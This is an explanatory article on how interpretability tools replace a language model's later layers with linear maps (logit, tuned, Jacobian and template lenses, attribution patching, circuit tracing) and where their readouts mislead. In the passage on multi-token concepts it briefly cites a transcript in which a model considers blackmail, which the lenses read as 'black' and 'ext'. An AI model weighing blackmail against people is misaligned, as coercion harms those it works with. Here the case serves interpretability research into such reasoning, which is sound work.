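# Linear approximations of a network's later layers, and when they mislead interpretability readouts

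## What it means to replace later layers with a linear map

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word of a text by passing it through a long stack of layers. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computation inside those layers, and much of it concerns activations, the vectors of numbers that the network computes at intermediate points. What an activation means depends on what the rest of the network does with it, and the rest of the network is a large nonlinear function. Several widely used tools replace that function with a linear map, which multiplies the activation by a matrix and sometimes adds a constant vector. *Downstream computation* means everything the network does after the layer and position under study, and a *linear surrogate* is the linear map that replaces it. A surrogate is faithful to the extent that its results match those of the full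 network, including when someone changes the activation.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. From then on it keeps one vector at every token position, which researchers call the residual stream. In Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the residual stream is a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer reads from it through a linear projection and adds a result back. A layer has two parts, an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update as

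h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where h_ℓ is the stream after layer ℓ and h′_ℓ is the stream once the attention block has added its output. Because every update is an addition, whatever one layer writes travels on to the end unless a later layer cancels it.

Attention moves information between positions. A block contains several attention heads, and each head determines where to read and what to copy. It computes a score for each available position, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then applies a fixed linear transformation to the vectors at those positions and adds the results in proportion to the weights. Elhage and colleagues stress that choosing where to read and choosing what to copy are separable operations. A head is nonlinear because its attention weights depend on the stream, so if those weights stay fixed,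 the head is a linear function of the stream.

The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix. The original transformer used the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Before each block reads from the stream, a normalization step rescales the vector to a standard size. Barez and colleagues note that for one fixed input this step is close to a constant rescaling, which can be folded into the neighbouring weights. But the scaling factor differs between inputs. After the last layer, the model normalizes once more and multiplies by the unembedding matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit. A final softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

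A transformer consists mostly of linear operations with nonlinear ones in between. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda counts five sources of nonlinearity: the attention softmax, the MLP's nonlinear function, the multiplication of copied vectors by attention weights, normalization, and the final softmax. Nanda still calls transformers "shockingly linear objects", and the case for replacing later layers with a linear map rests on that impression.

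### Why researchers want a short cut

One reason to replace later layers with a linear map is to read a middle-layer vector as words. The unembedding matrix translates final-layer vectors into words, but it isn't guaranteed to give meaningful results for vectors from earlier in the network. A linear surrogate carries the middle-layer vector forward to the final layer, where the matrix can translate it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) told Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to evaluate 3² − 2 in its head while copying out an unrelated sentence about a painting. They then applied a surrogate called the Jacobian lens partway through the word "crookedly". The top words were "arithmetic" and "math" in early layers, then "nine", and later "seven". In the last few layers the readout switched to the rest of "crookedly", and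 none of the arithmetic appeared in the model's output.

The other motive is to reduce computation. To find out whether a component matters, one can replace its activation with the value it takes on another input, rerun the model and measure how the output changes. This method, called activation patching, needs a separate run for every component. According to Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, the language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. A linear approximation called attribution patching estimates the effects of all of them from two forward passes and one backward pass. For the attention heads of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model, on a prompt of 100 tokens, Nanda estimates that it reduces computation by a factor of roughly 30,000.

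Linear maps are also additive, so the effect a surrogate assigns to an attention block is the sum of the effects it assigns to the block's heads. A researcher can therefore break a score into parts without computing anything new. Effects in the full network may not add up this way, since two components may matter only in combination.

### Tangents, averages and regressions

Write f for the downstream computation, a for the activation and d for a change in it. The first-order Taylor approximation is

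f(a + d) ≈ f(a) + J d.

Here J is the Jacobian of f at a, the matrix whose entries give the rate at which each output changes with each input. In one dimension, it is the slope of the tangent line. As d approaches zero, the error shrinks faster than d. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* that the approximation is usable over a smaller range where f curves strongly, and that J is specific to the point where it is computed.

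A surrogate built from the Jacobian at a single input is a tangent, so its estimates can be wrong when the slope changes away from that input. For example, a unit with a threshold, y = max(0, x − 1), stays at zero until x passes 1 and then rises with slope 1. If x increases from 0.5 to 3, the output rises from 0 to 2, but the tangent predicts no change because the slope at 0.5 is 0. If x then decreases from 3 to 0, the output falls by 2, but the tangent predicts a fall of 3, which is 50% too large, because the slope at 3 is 1.

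A second option is to compute the Jacobian at many inputs and average the results. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to put a concept into words with how it uses the concept in that prompt, and that averaging over prompts should leave the general tendency. But Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that the average need not behave like any of the Jacobians that went into it. For example, if the threshold unit's input x is 0.5 half the time and 3 the other half, its average slope is 0.5, but its slope is not 0.5 at any input.

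One can also fit a linear map to data, which works even if f has no derivatives. Ordinary least squares picks the matrix W and constant b that minimize the average squared difference between f(a) and W a + b. Yan and colleagues give the solution as W = Cov(f(a), a) Cov(a)⁻¹, the covariance of outputs with activations times the inverse of the covariance of the activations. They call the result a compromise slope over the data distribution. For the same two values of x, the regression line runs through both points and has slope 0.8.

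| Surrogate for y = max(0, x − 1) | Slope | Estimate for x from 0.5 to 3 (true change 2) | Estimate for x from 3 to 0 (true change −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent at the starting point | 0 at x = 0.5, 1 at x = 3 | 0 | −3 |
| Average of the two tangents | 0.5 | 1.25 | −1.5 |
| Regression on the two points | 0.8 | 2 | −2.4 |

The regression is exact for the move between 0.5 and 3 because it was fitted to those two points, but it overshoots when x goes to 0, which is outside its data. With more data points on both sides of the threshold, no straight line would fit them all. Yan and colleagues distinguish this remaining error, which no choice of slope can remove, from the error caused by using the average slope instead of the better-fitting regression slope. They show that the two slopes are equal when the activations follow a normal distribution. Two isolated points are far from normally distributed,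 so the slopes here differ, at 0.5 and 0.8.

In the Taylor formula, the Jacobian J multiplies a change in the activation, d, but a readout often multiplies J by the activation itself. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, observe that multiplying the gradient by the input amounts to measuring the change from an input of all zeros. They give the example of a ReLU with a threshold at 10. As the input rises past the threshold, the product of gradient and input jumps from 0 to slightly more than 10, although the output is still close to 0. The product is too large because it omits the constant term of −10.

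### What a readout may claim, and how it can be wrong

If a surrogate ranks "nine" first, the result can be read as a claim about content (the activation represents the number nine), a forecast (the model is about to output "nine"), or a counterfactual claim (removing this part of the activation would change what the model does later). In the copying experiment, the forecast would be wrong even if the content claim were right, because the next token was the tail of "crookedly". The content claim can also be true when the counterfactual claim is false, if the activation carries information that no later layer uses. Barez and colleagues therefore require a feature, the internal counterpart of a concept, to have an activation that both predicts the presence of the concept and has a causal bearing on it.

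A tangent gives the most direct evidence about the counterfactual claim, at least for small changes, and a regression on the model's output gives evidence about the forecast. Neither measures content, which is what people usually want to know about. Concluding from either one that "the activation represents nine" requires an additional argument.

The worst mistake in a search for causes is to miss one, as happens with the threshold unit at x = 0.5. Kramár and colleagues describe another case, in which a component affects the output by two routes with nearly opposite effects. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a true total of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 11 per cent, the estimated total is 0.01, a hundred times too small, though the estimate for each part was nearly right. Nanda considers such false negatives worse than false positives,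 because a researcher who checks the highest-scoring components by exact patching will discard the false positives but never look at the remaining components. This argument assumes that the researcher does the check, and someone who reads a word off a lens without checking it can still be misled by a false positive.

Exact interventions can also miss important effects. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a small network whose output stays at 1 as long as its two inputs sum to at least 1. When both inputs are 1, setting either one to zero doesn't change the output, and the gradient is also zero, even though the output depends entirely on the two inputs together. A surrogate can therefore agree perfectly with single-component patching and still leave out something that matters.

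False causes and wrong signs need a function that turns around. Take y = x² at x = −1, where the slope is −2. Moving to x = 1 leaves the output unchanged, but the tangent estimates a change of −4. Moving to x = 2 raises the output by 3, and the estimate is −6. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the general error of the tangent estimate for a scalar output as

½ dᵀH d + a remainder,

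where H is the matrix of second derivatives at the starting point. For x² the remainder is zero and the first term accounts for the whole discrepancy: 4 in one case, 9 in the other. Once this term is about as large as the estimate itself, they note, curvature can alter the size of the estimate or its sign.

A surrogate may also output the model's likely answer instead of what the activation represents. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of the country in which Kyoto lies. To reach "Tokyo", it may first have to work out "Japan", an intermediate concept that appears in neither the question nor the answer. Now suppose a surrogate is trained to match the model's final prediction. At a layer where the activation represents Japan but nothing yet represents Tokyo, the surrogate does best by ranking "Tokyo" first, because the two go together in the training data. This correctly predicts the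 model's answer but misreports what the model has computed so far, and a reader can't tell that from the word alone. Gurnee and colleagues report this tendency to "skip ahead" in the tuned lens, a readout trained in this way.

### Nonlinearity, attention and context

Zhang and Wang find that these errors come mostly from curvature in the downstream network, not in the component whose activation changes. MLP thresholds and normalization both contribute. Because normalization rescales vectors, lengthening one has no effect on the output. A linear approximation of normalization therefore discards any change along the vector and passes on changes perpendicular to it. This is accurate for small changes but can be badly off for replacing an entire residual-stream vector. Nanda expected the approximation to work almost perfectly for such replacements near the final layer, where little computation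 remains, but found that normalization made it inaccurate.

Attention needs separate treatment because its weights saturate. If every other score stays fixed, a weight follows an S-shaped curve as its own score rises, flat near zero and flat near one. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) calculates that the score must rise by about log(1/α) to make a small weight α large. For a weight of 0.001, that is a rise of about 6.9, which brings the weight to one half, while the tangent at the starting point predicts only 0.008. A gradient therefore captures almost none of the effect when a head starts to read from a new position. How often this matters depends on the intervention. *Whose Effect Is It?* found that swapping in a whole activation from another input kept 0.90 of its effect when the attention weights were frozen, but that much of the unintended effect of interventions along trained directions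 came through those weights.

A fixed surrogate can be wrong even where every individual tangent is accurate, because the effect of a direction can depend on context. Ostrow and colleagues give the example of a prompt that begins by declaring today to be "opposite day", after which the model must process the same concepts differently. Suppose a direction in the residual stream raises the score of "yes" by one unit in ordinary prompts and lowers it by one unit after such a declaration. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common, the average effect is zero, and an averaged Jacobian gives the direction no influence on "yes". If ordinary prompts make up nine tenths of the corpus, the average is 0.8, which is close to the true effect in ordinary prompts but has the wrong sign for the others.

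## Fixed maps for reading a layer: the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses

To read any layer on any prompt, a researcher needs one map per layer that stays the same from text to text. The logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses all have the form

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)),

where W_U is the unembedding matrix, and the matrix A_ℓ and constant b_ℓ replace the layers after ℓ. Each lens takes in the vector from a single position, so it has no access to what attention will later bring in from elsewhere in the text. The lenses differ only in how researchers obtain A_ℓ and b_ℓ.

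### The logit lens

The logit lens sets A_ℓ to the identity and b_ℓ to zero, which amounts to treating a middle-layer vector as if it were already the final one. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, credit it to the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who decoded every layer of OpenAI's GPT-2 this way in 2020 and found that the results converged fairly steadily on the model's final prediction. If F_k is what layer k adds to the stream, the true logits are

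W_U norm(h_ℓ + Σ F_k(h_k)),

with the sum running over all the remaining layers. The logit lens drops the sum. It needs no training, and a readout costs one multiplication by the unembedding matrix.

Dropping the sum is safe if the later updates average out to roughly zero and a direction in the stream represents the same thing at every layer. Training enforces neither condition, and Belrose and colleagues found models that violate them. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top token was often just the input token. nostalgebraist later tried running the last layer in full before unembedding, which only partly helped with GPT-Neo.

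The logit lens is also biased towards some words regardless of the text. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged the probabilities it gave each token over a whole dataset and compared them with the same averages for the model's real output. They measured the gap as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are equal and grows as they differ more. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the gap was 4 to 5 bits. By comparison, the real outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, a model about 75 times larger, differed by 0.0068 bits. A word that ranks high in a logit-lens readout may therefore rank high on almost any text.

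### Fitting the map to data

One repair is to estimate the map from examples. Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, ran GPT-2 on 9,000 Wikipedia sentences and recorded the vectors at one random position in each. They then chose the matrix that minimizes

Σ ‖A h_ℓ − h_L‖²,

where h_L is the final-layer vector at the same position. This is ordinary least squares without a constant. In GPT-2's early layers, the top token after this linear short cut matched the full model's top token 28 to 45% of the time. Up to layer 44 of 48, that was more than 20 percentage points better than the identity map.

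They repeated the experiment on BERT, a model that fills in masked words, and judged by hand whether the top five tokens were grammatically plausible in the sentence. The fitted map produced plausible tokens 85.4% of the time and the identity map 52.8%. Plausibility is weak evidence about the middle layer's content, because a map fitted to the final layer should produce words that suit the sentence even if the middle layer does not yet encode any of them as a prediction.

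Squared error counts a mistake in every direction of the final vector equally, although the unembedding responds to some directions much more than to others. The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues therefore targets the output distribution. It adds a constant to account for later updates that don't average to zero, and a matrix to account for directions that change meaning between layers. Training adjusts both to minimize the average of

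KL(model's output distribution ‖ lens's output distribution).

Each layer's map starts at the identity and receives 250 updates, each computed on 2¹⁸ tokens, for about 66 million tokens in all. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked fairly well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model derived from it. The lens's KL divergence was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than that of a lens trained on Vicuna itself.

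Belrose and colleagues train the tuned lens to match the model's own output instead of the true next word, so that it isn't trained to supply facts the model hasn't learned. But the lens can still score well by predicting what later layers will do, or by making a good guess that doesn't depend on the activation. Gurnee and colleagues found the latter in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers. There the tuned lens's matrix was practically the identity, and removing its constant term made its readouts almost the same as the logit lens's. All of its advantage in those layers came from this constant, which is the same for every input.

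### Averaged Jacobians for a single relation

Another way to obtain a map is to differentiate the model. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, did this for a narrower problem three years before the Jacobian lens. They studied relations such as "plays the instrument", which links the subject Miles Davis to the object trumpet. Let s be the middle-layer vector at the last token of "Miles Davis", and o the final-layer vector from which the model predicts "trumpet". For each relation they took eight known facts, computed the Jacobian J_i of o with respect to s on each, and averaged:

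W = mean of J_i, b = mean of (o_i − J_i s_i).

Their estimate for a new subject is βWs + b. They added the factor β, which is greater than 1, because the averaged Jacobian underestimated how far the output moves. The likely reason is normalization, which removes changes of scale.

The map counted as faithful for a subject if its top token matched the full model's. On GPT-J, faithfulness exceeded 60% for almost half of 47 relations. A regression on the same number of examples did worse, and so did the logit lens. For some relations, such as a company's CEO or the tool that performs a task, the map's top token often differed from the model's. The test included only facts that GPT-J answered correctly, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain these failures. For such relations, the model computes the answer in a way that an average of local linear approximations doesn't capture.

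Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found the same spread on OLMo-3-7B, from 87.5% for a country's capital to 7.5% for a person's father. They suspected that the relation matters less than whether the subject's vector already contains the answer before anyone asks. To test this, they averaged Jacobians on the neutral prompt "{} is known for", with other entities of the same type in the blank, and applied the result to the subject's vector. They then measured how highly the output ranked the answer the model gives when asked about the relation. This score uses no information about the relation, yet its rank correlation with faithfulness across 28 relations was 0.74.

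The number of possible answers also matters. The map for the gender of a name, which has two possible answers, was 29 percentage points more faithful than the score predicted, while the map for a person's father, which has hundreds, was 38 points less faithful. Faithfulness counts only the first token of the answer, which can make a map look better than it is. When asked which university a person attended, the model began with "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a map can match that token without identifying the university. Rohweder and colleagues chose the layer and β on the same subjects they scored, so their percentages are probably somewhat too high.

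In their version of the map, the estimate is the average over examples of

o_i + β J_i (s − s_i).

The first term is a constant that doesn't depend on the subject. If β is too small, the constant dominates and the map returns much the same object for every subject. Hernandez and colleagues concluded that both the matrix and the constant are necessary, but none of their comparisons removed the constant alone. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) removed it on GPT-J and Llama-7b, and found that the averaged Jacobian alone did nearly as well for relations between word forms. How much the constant contributes probably depends on the relation.

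### How the Jacobian lens is built

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, of Gurnee and colleagues keeps the averaged Jacobian but drops the relation, the anchor and the scaling factor. This leaves one matrix J_ℓ per layer, with no constant term. Gurnee and colleagues fit J_ℓ as follows.

1. Run the model on a sequence of 128 tokens and store the residual stream at every layer and position.
2. Choose a target layer. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the default is the penultimate layer, because including the last one sometimes added noise to the readouts.
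3. Take one coordinate of the target vector, add it up over all positions, and backpropagate. A single backward pass gives the gradient of this total with respect to every earlier layer and position. Because a token can influence only its own position and later ones, the gradient at position t contains its effect on the present and the future.
4. Average the gradient over positions. The result is one row of the sequence's Jacobian. Repeat for every other coordinate.
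5. Average the Jacobians of 1,000 sequences drawn from text like the model's training data.

To read an activation, they multiply it by J_ℓ, normalize, and apply the unembedding:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

When the target is the penultimate layer, the J-lens skips the last layer, just as the logit lens skips all the layers after the one being read. It also leaves normalization out of the derivative and applies it once at the end. Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *REVEAL* that this differs from averaging the derivatives of the logits, because the derivative of the normalization step changes with the context.

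Fitting takes a lot of computation because each sequence needs as many backward passes as the stream has coordinates, although these can run in batches. For *jspace-lenses*, a set of fitted matrices for public models, fitting the matrices for a 1.3-billion-parameter model on a laptop took about nine minutes per prompt, and the developer stopped after 40 prompts. At that rate, 1,000 prompts would have taken about six days. The documentation of *jacobian-lens*, Anthropic's published code, describes about 100 prompts as usable. After fitting, a readout needs one extra matrix multiplication per layer.

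### Summing or averaging over later positions

Gurnee and colleagues define J_ℓ as an expectation over source positions t, target positions t′ ≥ t and prompts. Their pseudocode instead sums over target positions and averages only over source positions and prompts. Whether this difference matters depends on how one reads the expectation.

If every pair of positions counts equally, the expectation divides the sum over pairs by the number of pairs, which is 128 × 129 / 2 = 8,256 for a sequence of 128 tokens. The pseudocode divides the same sum by 128, so its matrix is 64.5 times larger but otherwise identical. Normalization cancels this factor, so the ranking of words stays the same.

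Averaging over each source's targets separately, and then over sources, would give the pairs unequal weights. The first position has 128 targets and the last has only itself, so the last position's effect on itself would count 128 times as much as the first position's effect on any one target. Effects on the current position would receive 4.2% of the total weight instead of 1.6%, which would bias the lens towards the next token. For sequences of equal length, only this separate averaging reweights the source positions, although Du and colleagues warn that replacing the sum with a uniform mean over pairs would generally do so.

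Whether to include later positions at all matters more. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested and made public, explains why with the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". By the token "Jordan", the model has retrieved "basketball" along with other facts about him, but "basketball" is very unlikely to be the next word. A lens that measures only the effect on the next word could easily miss it. The review notes that J-lens variants restricted to one position scored only slightly better than the logit lens.

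The readout also depends on the baseline, which for the J-lens is an activation of zero. Rohweder and colleagues tried subtracting the vectors of other entities first, hoping that "Russia" would give "vodka" or "Kremlin" instead of "Europe". This did bring out contrasts, but the readout then depended on which entity they subtracted. Subtracting a Spanish person's vector from a French person's brings out "French", while subtracting another French person's suppresses it. The J-lens avoids this instability, but it also reports what the activation shares with many others.

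### One direction per token

The product W_U J_ℓ has one row, v_w, for each token w in the vocabulary. The inner product of v_w with the activation is the token's score before normalization. Du and colleagues show that when normalization divides the vector by its root mean square, as is common, the divisor is the same for every token. The ranking then depends only on the inner products, as long as the rows include the fixed weights that normalization applies to each coordinate. A researcher who cares about a single concept can therefore compute one inner product and ignore the rest of the vocabulary.

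The same rows can serve to change an activation. Adding a multiple of v_w steers the model towards w, and removing the activation's component along v_w is an ablation. To swap one concept for another, Gurnee and colleagues put the two rows side by side as the columns of a matrix V, compute the coordinates c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse, and replace h by

h + V(c′ − c),

where c′ is c with its two entries exchanged. The part of h perpendicular to both directions stays as it was.

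Writing with these vectors requires more than reading with them. Because v_w is a gradient, moving along it raises the lens's score for w faster than any other move of the same length, but this doesn't imply that the model stores the concept along v_w. There are also more tokens than dimensions, so the vectors overlap, and moving along one changes the scores of others. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of nonnegative combinations of a few J-lens directions. They usually allow up to 25 directions at a time, and find that the best such combination accounts for at most 10% of the variance in activations, so a short list of words from the lens leaves most of the variance undescribed.

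### Concepts that span several tokens

The lens has one direction per token, so it can name only concepts that have a single-token name. "Prompt injection" appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to connect them. In a transcript where a model considers blackmail, the J-lens gave the fragments "black" and "ext". Numbers have the same problem in models that split them into digits. The review argues that such a model probably has a direction for twenty-two, but no token corresponds to it. If a word is missing from a readout, that is therefore poor evidence that the model isn't representing the concept.

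Differentiating the probability of the whole word doesn't solve this easily. The model can produce the second token of "blackmail" only after the first, so the calculation would have to sample the opening tokens.

Gurnee and colleagues tried a different route, the template lens. They listed about 12,700 common words and asked Claude to write short passages that lead up to each one and stop just before it. The mean activation at the end of the passages for word w is μ_w, and the template is

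t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ),

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of activations over all the passages and λ is a small stabilizing constant. This is the direction that best separates contexts where w comes next from contexts where it doesn't, under the usual assumptions of linear discriminant analysis. If activations followed a normal distribution and the probability of w depended on nothing else, t_w would be proportional to the average gradient of that probability. Neither condition holds exactly.

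On 126 questions whose hidden intermediate concept was one to four tokens long, the J-lens named single-token concepts well but got sharply worse as the words grew longer, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. On one question the template lens ranked "photosynthesis" first, while the J-lens gave only "phot". Swapping templates could also change the model's answer. Asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model answered "Russian", and replacing the Tchaikovsky template with the Beethoven one changed the answer to "German". Making the same swap with the J-lens directions for the first token of each name did not. For single-token concepts, neither lens was consistently better.

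The template lens also has several faults. In early layers it sometimes skips ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does, which is unsurprising since a template is in effect a regression on the next word. Even in the final layer it predicts the next word poorly. When the next word was in its vocabulary, that word ranked in the top ten only 67% of the time. A few words also ranked high in many transcripts where they had no apparent relevance, and Gurnee and colleagues deleted them from the list. The lens requires a word list chosen in advance and a few hundred forward passes for each word.

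To avoid being limited to the word list, they also built an oracle lens by training one model to propose phrases and another to turn those phrases into template vectors. On the blackmail transcript, it produced "personal leverage over him". But its phrases accounted for only 31% of the variance in activations after all directions were rescaled to equal variance, and its targets come from the templates.

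### What each map is fitted to match

| Map | What it matches | Constant term | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Nothing; assumes later layers add nothing | None | Misreads directions that change meaning between layers |
| Linear short cut | Final-layer vector, by squared error | None | Reports what usually follows from the activation |
| Tuned lens | Model's output distribution | Fitted | Reports the likely answer, or what is likely on any text |
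| Relation map | Average local slope within one relation | Averaged from examples | Fails where the slope varies between subjects |
| J-lens | Average local slope over general text | None | Misses effects that exist only in some contexts or only for large changes |
| Template lens | Contexts in which the word comes next | Mean subtracted beforehand | Reports words that merely accompany the context |

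The review argues that a Jacobian shows only what an activation contains now, because an infinitesimal change is too small to trigger further processing, while a regression also picks up what the model will compute later. This is right for processing that works like a switch. Suppose a later layer adds Paris with strength 5 whenever an activation contains France with strength above 1. A regression on texts where France is either 0 or 2 gives Paris a slope of 2.5, so when France is 2, it puts Paris at 5 and ranks it above France. The derivative of Paris with respect to France is zero at both 0 and 2, so an average of Jacobians over the same texts reports only France.

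The argument fails if the later layer adds 2.5 units of Paris for every unit of France, because the tangent then has the same slope as the regression and the J-lens also ranks Paris first. Such near-linear lookups do occur, and the relation maps of Hernandez and colleagues are examples. Averaging the Jacobian over general text reduces the problem. If only one text in ten calls for the capital, the average slope falls to 0.25, and Paris scores 0.5 against 2 for France. The slope of a regression on the same texts would also fall, but it would still include Paris components that attention copies from an earlier sentence, if texts about France tend to mention Paris. The Jacobian excludes these components because it holds the other positions' vectors at that layer fixed.

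## Linear models of a single input: attribution patching and frozen components

The logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses apply the same map to every text. To explain one output on one prompt, a researcher can instead build a linear map for that prompt alone. This map can use the slopes, attention weights and normalization factors from the model's run on that prompt, but each new prompt needs a new map.

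### Activation patching and its gradient estimate

Activation patching compares two prompts that differ in a controlled way. Suppose a researcher wants to know which attention heads help a model complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". They pair this prompt with the same sentence about a baseball player and choose a metric M, a single number computed from the model's output. Here M could be the logit of "basketball" minus the logit of "baseball". Let a be one head's activation on the first prompt and a + d its activation on the second. The researcher reruns the model on the first prompt with a + d in place of a and lets all later layers respond. The true effect of the patch is

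M(a + d) − M(a).

Attribution patching estimates this effect from the first-order Taylor approximation. Because M is a single number, its Jacobian has only one row, the gradient ∇M(a), and the estimate is

∇M(a) · d.

Exact patching of n components takes n + 2 forward passes, one for each of the two prompts and one for each patch. Attribution patching takes three passes, regardless of n. Two forward passes give a and d for every component, and one backward pass computes all the gradients. Each component then needs only an inner product.

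The estimate depends on which prompt the model runs on when the gradient is computed. Zhang and Wang describe putting activations from the original, "clean" prompt into a run on the altered, "corrupted" one. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, put corrupted activations into the clean run. Reversing the direction can change the size of the estimate as well as its sign. For the threshold unit y = max(0, x − 1), the tangent at x = 0.5 predicts no change in y when x rises to 3, but the tangent at x = 3 predicts a fall of 2.5 when x returns to 0.5.

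Attribution patching also fails when the metric M is the KL divergence between the patched and original outputs. This divergence is zero before any patch and can never be negative, so the unpatched run is a minimum, where every gradient is zero. Every component therefore gets a score of zero, whatever its true effect. Syed and colleagues avoid the problem by using metrics such as the difference between two logits.

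### From components to circuits

Patching a head shows that it matters but not which later components use its output. Syed and colleagues therefore score edges. An edge connects a component to a later one that reads its output, and patching the edge changes what that one reader receives while all the others still receive the original. If e is the earlier component's contribution to the later one's input, and e′ is the same contribution on the other prompt, the score is the absolute value of

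(e′ − e) · ∂M/∂e.

A model with 150 components can have up to 11,175 edges, but one backward pass computes the gradients needed to score them all. A component's input is the sum of the contributions that reach it, so every edge into the same component has the same gradient. Syed and colleagues average each edge's score over many pairs of prompts and keep the k highest-scoring edges as the circuit, the subnetwork that carries out the task.

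Syed and colleagues compared the result of their gradient method with that of Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC), which tests edges by exact patching and needs a forward pass for each test. They judged both methods against circuits that earlier researchers had worked out for three tasks, such as completing the documentation of a Python function. The gradient method recovered these circuits better than ACDC on two of the tasks, although its scores for individual edges agreed only weakly with exact patching where they checked. Evidently, a rough estimate can be good enough to separate important edges from unimportant ones. They caution that circuits found by people are imperfect, so agreement with those circuits is a noisy measure of success.

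Keeping the top k edges also assumes that edges contribute independently. Zhang and Wang show that when two components are patched together, their joint effect contains, to second order, an extra term d₁ᵀ H₁₂ d₂, where H₁₂ holds the mixed second derivatives of M with respect to both activations. No score for a single component includes this term, and the number of such terms grows with the square of the number of components. Two components that matter only in combination can therefore both score near zero and be left out of the circuit.

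### Freezing attention

A gradient accounts for every way in which a small change can affect the output, including changes to the attention weights. One can also hold those weights fixed. Let A_ij be the weight that a head at position i gives to position j, and let W be the matrix it applies to the vectors it copies. Its output is the sum over j of A_ij W x_j. If the vectors change slightly, by dx_j, the output changes by

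Σ A_ij W dx_j + Σ dA_ij W x_j.

The sum with dx_j is the effect of changing the content while the attention weights stay fixed, and the sum with dA_ij is the effect of changing those weights on the original content. Attribution patching includes both sums. Frozen attention includes only the first, so it isn't a tangent to the full network.

What it offers in return is a complete decomposition into paths. Elhage and colleagues introduced the idea as a thought experiment for transformers without MLPs, in which they also set normalization aside. Run the model once and record all attention weights, then run it again with those weights fixed. The logits are now a linear function of the input tokens. If H₁ and H₂ are the two frozen attention layers of a small model, the final residual stream is

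(I + H₂)(I + H₁)x = x + H₁x + H₂x + H₂H₁x.

Multiplying the four terms by the unembedding gives each term's contribution to every logit. The term x is the token's own vector. It passes through no layer, so it can represent only which words tend to follow which. The term H₂H₁x is information that the first layer moved and the second moved again. Each H is a sum over heads, so the terms split further into paths through individual heads. Extending this to models with normalization requires also fixing each scaling factor at its value on the prompt.

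An earlier head can change what a later head copies, which Elhage and colleagues call V-composition. It can also change the later head's queries or keys, the vectors that determine its attention weights, which they call Q-composition and K-composition. Freezing the attention weights preserves only V-composition. In the small two-layer models they studied, paths through two heads in succession tended to matter little, while Q- and K-composition made the second layer's attention patterns much more expressive. Freezing can therefore discard the more important part of the interaction between heads.

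### Local replacement models

In a full transformer with attention and normalization frozen, the MLPs are still nonlinear. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network trained to reproduce the MLPs' outputs. The transcoder has millions of features, but only about a hundred are active at a typical token in the paper's 18-layer research model. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer, becomes active if its input exceeds a threshold, and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

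On its own, the transcoder is a rough substitute for the research model's MLPs. When 10 million transcoder features replaced the MLPs, the resulting model's top token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard, since it included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

For a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They fix the attention weights and normalization factors at their original values, and at each layer and position they add a constant equal to the difference between the MLP's output and the transcoder's. On that prompt, every activation and logit matches the original exactly.

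From this model they compute an attribution graph, whose nodes include active features, input tokens and output logits. The weight of the edge from feature s to feature t is

a_s × w_st,

where a_s is the activation of s. The factor w_st sums over all the linear paths that lead from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen heads. Because everything between the features is linear, t's total input before its threshold is exactly the sum of its incoming edges.

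Given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the research model continues with "DAG". The graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote each word's initial in the correct position, and then to "DAG". "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by changing attention patterns, which the graph leaves out.

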